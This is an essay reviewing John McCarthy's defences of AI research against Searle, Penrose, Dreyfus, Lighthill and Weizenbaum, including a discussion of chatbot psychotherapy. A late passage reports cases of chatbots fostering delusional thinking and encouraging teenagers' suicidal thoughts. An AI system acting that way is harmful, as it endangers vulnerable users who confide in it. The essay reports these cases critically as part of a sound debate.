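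McCarthy found a gap in Searle's argument, since the man's ignorance does not prove that the program is ignorant, but this does not show that the program understands. Searle grants that the conversation is flawless, so more conversation could not settle the question. He and McCarthy could agree on everything that happens in the room and still disagree about whether the program understands, unless they first agreed on what understanding is. McCarthy had suggested in 1979 that it involves knowing a collection of facts, including general laws, from which one can deduce the answers to questions. A program could be tested for such knowledge, but Searle would not have accepted this as a test of understanding.

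### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Roger Penrose thought mathematics could settle the question. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statement about numbers unprovable. He also showed how to construct such a statement, called a Gödel sentence, from the system's axioms and rules.

Penrose learned the details of Gödel's theorem as a graduate student at Cambridge in 1952–53. His views were then close to what people now call strong AI, and the theorem changed his mind. Suppose a program captured every method mathematicians can use to establish a truth. If they could examine the program and see that it was sound, meaning that it never proves anything false, they could also see that its Gödel sentence was true. The program could not prove that sentence, so it would not have captured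 all their methods. Penrose concluded that human understanding is not computation. Since brains are physical, he argued that physics must include some process no computer can simulate, and he looked for it in a future theory uniting quantum mechanics with gravity.

McCarthy's simplest reply to Penrose was that a program can construct a Gödel sentence too, with one line of Lisp. He imagined Penrose asking a mathematics program which logical system it uses, so that he can give it a true sentence it can't prove. The program offers to do the same for Penrose if he names his own system. When Penrose says that he doesn't use a fixed system, the program replies that it can use any system he likes. It compares his challenge to a contest where the player who names the larger number wins and the program has to go first.

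Penrose's argument applies to a program that can only deduce theorems from one set of axioms. But a program can also use set theory to reason about axiom systems in general, and then it can prove Gödel's theorem like any other theorem. Shankar had already proved a version of it with an interactive theorem prover in 1986.

A program can also add a statement of its system's consistency to the axioms, then do the same for the new system, and so on. A defender of Penrose might say that any program can do this only up to some limit, which a person could find by reading its code. The dispute is then about how to write down certain infinite numbers and prove that the notation works. McCarthy (1995) followed the dispute to this point in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, his review of Penrose's second book, and found it implausible that human thought in general could depend on anything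 so technical.

McCarthy suspected that Penrose was using kinds of reasoning that Penrose implicitly denied to machines. Penrose reasons about theories as objects and prefers the simplest explanation of a phenomenon, but his hypothetical computer does neither. Preferring the simplest explanation is nonmonotonic reasoning of the kind McCarthy had formalised with circumscription.

Penrose had also written that AI researchers had no idea how to make a program aware of anything. McCarthy responded with a design in which one part of the program's memory is its "consciousness", and the program can reason only with sentences in that part. Some sentences appear there automatically, such as one recording who has just come into the room. Others appear when the program observes itself, for example to check whether it knows somebody's telephone number.

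It is surprisingly hard for the program to find out that it does not know the number, because it has to show that no number follows from its beliefs. Showing this would also prove that its beliefs are consistent, since inconsistent beliefs imply everything, and Gödel proved that a system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. McCarthy's solution was for the program to conclude only that if its beliefs are consistent, the number does not follow from them.

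Penrose (1996) replied in the journal *Psyche* to McCarthy and eight other reviewers. He said it was easy to define awareness or understanding in computational terms, but such definitions did not convince him that they captured the qualities people have. He also complained that almost everyone had missed the main new argument of *Shadows of the Mind*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a system F captures all the methods of proof available to me, or "I am F" for short.
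2. Then F is sound, and so is F′, which consists of F and the statement "I am F".
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just seen that it must be true if I am F, which is exactly the kind of thing F′ should be able to establish. So I am not F.

The philosopher David Chalmers was the only reviewer to discuss this argument in detail. According to Penrose, Chalmers objected to the second step, arguing in *Minds, Machines, And Mathematics* (1995) that nobody can consistently know that their own reasoning is sound. Penrose answered that the contradiction disappears if the reasoner makes claims only about whether particular computations ever stop.

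Even if that restriction removes the contradiction, it does not explain how mathematicians could know that all their methods are sound. Without that knowledge, they can conclude only that the Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the system can usually prove that much itself. Penrose argued that mathematicians can correct their errors by comparing them with an ideal standard, but this does not mean they know their methods will never produce errors. McCarthy's imaginary program trusts an extended system only as far as it trusts the notation for the infinite numbers used to build it. If Penrose is more confident in the system, the program will still use it, but will rely on him to vouch for the results. Human mathematicians also work without certainty when they accept the axiom of choice without proof.

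Ten years later, in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, McCarthy (2006) complained that, as far as he had seen, Penrose answered objections without citing the critics. That was unfair to the *Psyche* reply, where Penrose had repeatedly named McCarthy and the others.

Penrose also made claims in that reply that people can now check. He did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could converse in the easy, intelligent-sounding way of the fictional robot he wrote for *Shadows of the Mind*. He expected sensitive questioning to expose most machines that lacked real understanding. He mentioned a set of chess problems that had separated people from computers almost completely, some of them easy for people and hard for computers and others the reverse. He even thought that simulating the actions of a conscious being would require non-computational physics.

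Today's AI systems are programs running on ordinary computers, and they converse fluently. In 2026 they proved major theorems that mathematicians had left open. It is now very hard to maintain that research mathematics requires something no computer can do. Penrose's Gödel argument, however, concerns everything that mathematicians could ever recognise as true. A computer could in principle find any proof from standard axioms by searching for long enough, so finding a famous one does not refute his argument.

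The new proofs don't show that the systems are conscious either, since a proof is valid whether or not its author felt anything. Penrose did write that if a system simulated the outward effects of consciousness, a scientist would suspect that it was conscious. By that standard the conversations and proofs are evidence of consciousness, but weak evidence, because these systems learned from the writing of conscious people. McCarthy's account would require looking inside a system to see whether it observes its own beliefs and reasons about them. Penrose's would require a new physical theory and evidence that brains use the physics it describes. He considered it especially important to look for quantum coherence in microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside cells.

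### Dreyfus and the sociologists

Hubert Dreyfus objected to the attempt to write knowledge down. Brey (2001) recounts that when Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT in the early 1960s, his students told him that Minsky's laboratory was making his theories of knowledge and perception obsolete. He began discussing computers with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) is the last version of a book he first published in 1972.

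Dreyfus argued that people depend on a background sense of what matters in a situation, and that experts mostly use this sense without consulting rules. In a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, he wrote that psychological notions are so bound up with the rest of human life that it may be impossible to state them in the "explicit, context-free way" that a program needs. He conceded that a catalogue of AI's failures would not prove intelligent machines impossible, but he thought optimists had to show how programmers could either ignore the human context or put it into the machine.

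In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) accepted the Dreyfus brothers' history of AI as roughly correct, but pointed out that it left out his own 1958 programme. He wrote that this programme had looked difficult from the start, so he had always thought AI would probably be a difficult scientific problem. This fairly answers the charge that AI's founders were overconfident, at least in his own case, but it does not address the argument about context. McCarthy hoped to answer that argument with better logic, in which new facts could override a rule and a program could reason about contexts as objects.

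In 1996 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published five reviews of Dreyfus's book, including one by McCarthy, together with a response. The sociologist H. M. Collins (1996), in the review *Embedded or embodied*, accepted Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but thought the book had three essential faults.

Dreyfus was right that nobody would manage to write down most of what people know, but wrong to the extent that he took this as a reason to doubt that computers could be clever. Language models learned much of this background knowledge from examples, so nobody had to ignore it or spell it out. Their success supports both Dreyfus's criticism of McCarthy's method and McCarthy's confidence that machines could be clever. Physical skills are a harder test for language models because people rarely put them into words.

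Collins had also contributed to *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Brian Bloomfield, which McCarthy (1989) reviewed. Most of the review complains about the contributors' evidence. One contributor's 124 notes cited none of the previous 30 years of technical work on AI. Another wrote about the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, apparently without interviewing the participants or reading the proposal. McCarthy joked that the contributors might have thought it unfair to consult primary sources about living people, given that Socrates is known mainly through Plato. He did praise a chapter on research institutions for its attention to detail.

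McCarthy took Collins more seriously. Collins described a cricket match in which one side accidentally had an extra man on the field and nobody noticed until much later. The official had to weigh fairness, the players, the spectators and the need to keep the game going, without a rule for how to do so. Collins doubted that an AI system could do this. McCarthy agreed that adding more rules of cricket would not help. He thought formal theories of context might, though he admitted they "still may not work".

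McCarthy rejected claims to have shown that nobody could formalise common sense. He wrote that anyone who wanted to show that something was impossible had to prove a theorem, as Gödel and Turing did. That was too strict, because an attempt to write down common sense can be hopeless in practice without being impossible in principle. More reasonably, he also asked the critics to describe the easiest task they thought a computer could not do.

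## Whether AI research should be funded or done at all

James Lighthill and Joseph Weizenbaum questioned whether AI research should continue, whereas Penrose and Dreyfus argued about what machines could achieve. Lighthill doubted that Britain was getting much for its research money, and Weizenbaum thought some uses of computers would be wrong however well they worked.

### Lighthill's three categories

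In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving a growing number of applications for AI grants, and its chairman wanted an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading the literature and consulting researchers. His survey appeared in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*, along with comments from four other scientists. One of them was Donald Michie, who ran the AI laboratory at Edinburgh. Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories:

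- **A, advanced automation:** machines that replace people for a specific purpose, such as reading handwriting or working out the structure of a chemical
- **C, computer-based study of the central nervous system:** models of brains and behaviour that scientists can compare with experimental data
- **B, the bridge between them, or "building robots":** devices that mimic human abilities without doing a useful job

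Lighthill thought that automation and brain research had both made respectable progress, though less than people had expected. But he considered automation closer to control engineering, and brain research closer to biology, than either was to the other. He saw no reason to fund them as a single field unless robot research connected them, and he reported a widespread feeling that progress on robots had been even more disappointing. He suspected that people built robots partly because robots had always fascinated the public, and he passed on a theory that men do creative work to make up for being unable to bear children.

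These categories left out the study of problem solving in its own right. McCarthy defended this aim by arguing that how to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess seems to require looking ahead, whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Any solver also has to pick out the relevant information and divide the problem into parts. If McCarthy was right, researchers could study these requirements without building a product or explaining how the brain works.

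McCarthy used chess to show that AI had its own experimental results. Lighthill had written that a chess program's know-how lay in its evaluation function, the formula that scores a position, and the first chess programmers had assumed the same. Experiments showed that choosing which moves to examine mattered more, because a program that blundered had usually never examined the right line of play.

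McCarthy conceded that AI had been of limited use to other fields. Lisp and time-sharing came out of AI research, but people could have invented them without it. AI had helped neurophysiologists mainly by showing that some of their proposed mechanisms would not work. He claimed it had done more for psychology, where models with hidden internal data could produce behaviour that behaviourist models could not. A council that wanted only applications or brain science had some reason to hesitate to fund AI.

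### Combinatorial explosion and the chess bet

A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves. Looking ahead two moves for each side means considering about 30⁴ sequences, or 810,000. Four moves for each side gives 30⁸, or about 656 billion. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion, and it affects programs that search for proofs or plans as well as programs that play games.

According to McCarthy, Lighthill treated the combinatorial explosion as a fairly recent discovery that had ended hopes of solving hard problems by unguided theorem proving. McCarthy answered that AI researchers had recognised it from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics.

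That answers the charge of ignorance, but researchers could know about the combinatorial explosion and still be unable to control it. Complexity theory soon made the problem look worse. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge as saying that the key problems in planning, learning and reasoning all seemed to be NP-complete or harder. No known method for such problems avoids explosive growth in every case. Progress had to come from methods that worked on some cases and failed on others.

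McCarthy had a better answer to Lighthill's point that conventional engineers had outdone AI researchers at landing aircraft automatically. He replied that the engineers had radio signals and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. A plane would need AI to land on an unmarked dirt strip, because it would have to find the strip by sight and avoid cows and potholes. He thought driving a car in ordinary surroundings was harder still. Driverless taxis now do this in several cities, using computer vision and machine learning.

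Lighthill also complained that chess programs had reached only the standard of an "experienced amateur". McCarthy said that he would lose a £250 bet if they were no better by 1978. The bet was with David Levy, a Scottish chess master who had wagered in 1968 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. In 1978 Levy beat Chess 4.7, then the leading program, by 3½ to 1½, and McCarthy lost the bet.

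McCarthy was also wrong to expect that a master-level program would need "chess ideas", such as how to use a passed pawn together with a rook on the seventh rank. The chess machine Belle reached master level in 1983 mainly by searching very fast. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. People and machines both look ahead, as McCarthy said, but in such different amounts that the solver clearly matters too.

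### The faults McCarthy admitted

In the last part of his review, McCarthy asks "Did We Deserve It?" and answers partly yes. His example of the "look ma, no hands" disease was an AI newsletter that printed the scores of a computer chess tournament as if the programs were human players. He wanted to know why a program had missed the right move and how a future program might find it.

McCarthy accused some mathematicians of working only on theories they could already express mathematically. He also criticised researchers who invented a general scheme for intelligence, decided it could handle any problem, and published predictions that failed. He thought nobody had written a good general review of AI, probably because there was confusion within the field about its approaches and achievements. He judged that AI had been "only moderately successful", progressing faster than most social sciences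 and more slowly than many physical sciences.

In criticizing the mathematicians, McCarthy gave statistical decision theory as an example of good mathematics with little relevance to AI. That example has aged badly, since today's leading systems depend heavily on statistical learning. He also reported that most AI researchers expected to need better ways of representing knowledge before machines could acquire much of it for themselves, an expectation that language models have overturned.

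### Turbulence, and what the report did

*Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (McCarthy, 1990) answers Martin Lam, who had written about the Lighthill affair from a British civil servant's point of view. McCarthy recalled a televised debate with Lighthill at the Royal Institution in London, in which he defended AI's slow progress by pointing out that scientists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, who worked in that field, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. McCarthy was "completely floored", and was disappointed when the BBC cut the exchange. Other hydrodynamicists continued studying turbulence and made considerable advances.

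The story suggests that Lighthill gave up on difficult sciences too easily. It does not show how much money AI deserved, since a research council has to choose between many difficult sciences. McCarthy candidly estimated that AI might take between 5 and 500 years to reach human performance in all domains, a range so wide that it is little help in setting a budget.

McCarthy was more persuasive about planning. Japan's Fifth Generation project had goals for 1992 that depended on conceptual advances, which he argued no amount of money could produce on schedule. He bet that the expert systems of 2010 would owe little to the applied projects of the 1980s and 1990s.

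McCarthy's petition against *Computing the Future* came out of a similar argument in the United States. The report, published by the National Research Council in 1992, urged computer scientists to broaden their field by working more on applications and with other disciplines. This understandably worried McCarthy, who thought officials neglected basic science. But asking the council to withdraw the report was a drastic response to advice he could simply have disputed.

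People often blame Lighthill's report for the first "AI winter", a supposed collapse of funding and interest between 1974 and 1980. McCarthy thought the report had done little harm "except to the British competitive position". A later introduction to Lighthill and colleagues says British academics and funders suffered a massive loss of confidence in AI that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme did not begin until 1982.

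According to the historian writing in Communications of the ACM, the council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. The historian Jon Agar has used Lighthill's papers and the National Archives to study why the council commissioned the report. WeAreSTS, a University College London podcast, presents his work and links the report to Lighthill's firm belief that science should pay attention to the world's problems.

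It is much less clear that Lighthill affected other countries. In 1973 the US Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency, AI's main sponsor, from funding work without a direct military purpose. McCarthy also blamed such a restriction, the Mansfield Amendment, for pushing American researchers into short-term projects. Membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. This growth is difficult to reconcile with a general collapse, although membership measures interest rather than grants, and the few laboratories that had received most of the money may still have struggled.

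### Weizenbaum's objection

Weizenbaum became a critic of AI because of ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords in what a user typed and turning them into questions. If a user typed "I am unhappy", it could respond with a question about how long the user had been unhappy, without understanding the word. His secretary tried it and soon asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private.

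Others were enthusiastic about computer therapy. The Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby promoted it, and the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of booths where people could talk to a computer therapist for a few dollars a session. Weizenbaum was appalled, and argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers should not do certain tasks, "independent of whether computers can be made to do them".

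Bruce Buchanan (1976), a computer scientist at Stanford, reduced the book to an argument with two premises in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*. The first is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into language. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy. Buchanan found the first premise hard to apply. In an election, for example, people want officials to treat them as anonymous voters.

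McCarthy's review, "An Unreasonable Book", was far more hostile. He called the book "moralistic and incoherent" and accused its author of a "more-human-than-thou" attitude, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. He also listed what he took to be its five main points. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, went through them in turn:

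| The claim, as McCarthy understood it | Weizenbaum's answer |
|---|---|
| Computers cannot reason as powerfully as people | He set no limit on their intelligence, but thought it would always be alien to some human affairs |
| Computers should not do certain tasks | Yes, this was a main point |
| Science has given people a wrong view of life | Any system of thought gives a poor view of life if people accept no other |
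| Science is not the only or even the main source of knowledge | Few of the important decisions in anyone's life rest mainly on science |
| Certain people and institutions are bad | He would call very few people bad, but thought the US Defense Department was bad on the whole |

Weizenbaum was angriest that McCarthy had repeatedly traced the book's positions to the "new left", the radical movement of the 1960s. He compared this to calling someone a "pinko" or "commie". He also called it indecent of McCarthy to suggest that a struggle over jobs at MIT had motivated the book. McCarthy himself grew up in a communist family, and his politics later moved to the right.

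The book had political content. Weizenbaum opposed the Vietnam War and criticised colleagues for taking military money, as The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* recounts. But the source of an argument does not show whether it is sound. In one case the political label seems to have misled McCarthy. He dismissed as baseless and malicious the suggestion that the Pentagon wanted speech recognition to listen in on telephone calls. Weizenbaum replied that he had predicted only that governments and other large organisations would use it for snooping if they got it. Automated surveillance of communications has since become an ordinary political issue.

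They also disagreed about whether science is the main source of knowledge. Weizenbaum asked McCarthy how he knew that his children were biologically his. A DNA test can now answer that question better than anything else, which weakens the example. His general point is stronger, because people learn most of what they know from experience and from each other, without doing any science. McCarthy's own papers on common sense are about this kind of knowledge. The claim that knowledge comes from science is hardly worth disputing if "science" means all reasoning from evidence. It also leaves open how much a scientific fact should count when people decide what to do.

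McCarthy had a stronger case when he asked critics for reasons. Weizenbaum had questioned why scientists who wanted to halt some experiments on recombinant DNA felt they had to give reasons. Buchanan, who was much more sympathetic to Weizenbaum's book, objected to this too. If scientists give no reasons for stopping research that could both help and harm people, voters and legislators cannot make an informed decision.

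Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford, offered Weizenbaum a better argument than most of those in the book. Lederberg (1976) wrote that compassion and judgment draw on a lifetime of being human and having "shared love", which machines were unlikely to have. He rejected the rest of the case against trying to understand the mind. He thought biologists who believed that chemistry couldn't explain how cells reproduce had helped delay the discovery of how DNA works. That September, Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan that Lederberg had revised his review, apparently partly because of Weizenbaum's comments, while McCarthy seemed disinclined to change his.

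### Should a computer be a therapist?

McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed most clearly about psychotherapy. McCarthy wrote that using programs as therapists "would be moral if it would cure people". Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what the patient loses. He feared that computer therapy would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, and he could not see how it could cure anyone in a reasonable sense of the word.

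There is now evidence that a chatbot can relieve symptoms. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health treatment. The 210 adults in the trial had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Users improved more than the waiting-list group, and their symptoms fell by an average of 51% among those with depression and 31% among those with anxiety.

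The trial supports McCarthy, but it has limitations. The researchers compared Therabot with a waiting list, which tends to make a treatment look more effective than it is, and did not compare it with a human therapist. They also monitored the conversations so that they could step in if someone was in danger. People who use a commercial chatbot at home usually have no such protection.

Participants rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist. This is some evidence that the program did not make them feel like objects, though the trial did not measure that directly. It also fits Weizenbaum's other worry, which began with his secretary, that people would readily believe a program understood them.

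Most of the reported harms are of this second kind. Smithsonian magazine describes chatbot users who developed paranoid or delusional thinking, some with no history of mental illness, and parents who said chatbots had encouraged the suicidal thoughts of teenagers who later died. It also cites a 2025 study in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half used one regularly. The reported cases cannot show how often chatbots cause harm, or whether a particular death would have happened anyway, but they are serious enough that nobody should treat the Therabot results as conclusive about chatbots in general.

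McCarthy thought that once such programs existed, people should judge them by their costs and benefits. This rule is better than his remark about curing people because the patients who get worse are also taken into account. It is also better than Weizenbaum's ban, which would deny help to people like those in the trial, many of whom might otherwise have gone untreated. But Weizenbaum was right that a program can relieve a patient's symptoms and still do harm that a symptom score doesn't measure.

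### Other technologies, and the book's reception

The reviews of books on other subjects belong to the same dispute over who should be trusted to judge technology. McCarthy believed that scientists lost much of their value to society when they chose facts to support comforting views. His examples included computer scientists who claimed to have proved that missile defence could not work, and physicists who claimed that nuclear explosions could have no peaceful use. His choice of *Before It's Too Late* and *Weapons and Hope* for the collection fits this view. Theodore Roszak was a more direct opponent, since McCarthy had already linked him with Weizenbaum. In the draft *Review of his The Cult of Information* (1986), McCarthy granted that there was a cult of information and wondered whether Roszak had discovered it or invented it. McCarthy's trust in technology had limits, as his criticisms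 of AI research show, but he expected opponents of technology to produce evidence of harm.

No known review covers *Defending AI Research* as a whole, though *Formalizing Common Sense* received several, but its individual pieces did draw responses. After McCarthy reviewed Weizenbaum's book in *Physics Today*, the physicist Daniel Greenberger complained to the magazine in *Book-review complaint* (1977). He accepted that McCarthy had every right to defend himself, but called choosing him as reviewer "letting the wolf tend the sheep", as he thought readers were entitled to a reviewer whose own work the book did not attack.
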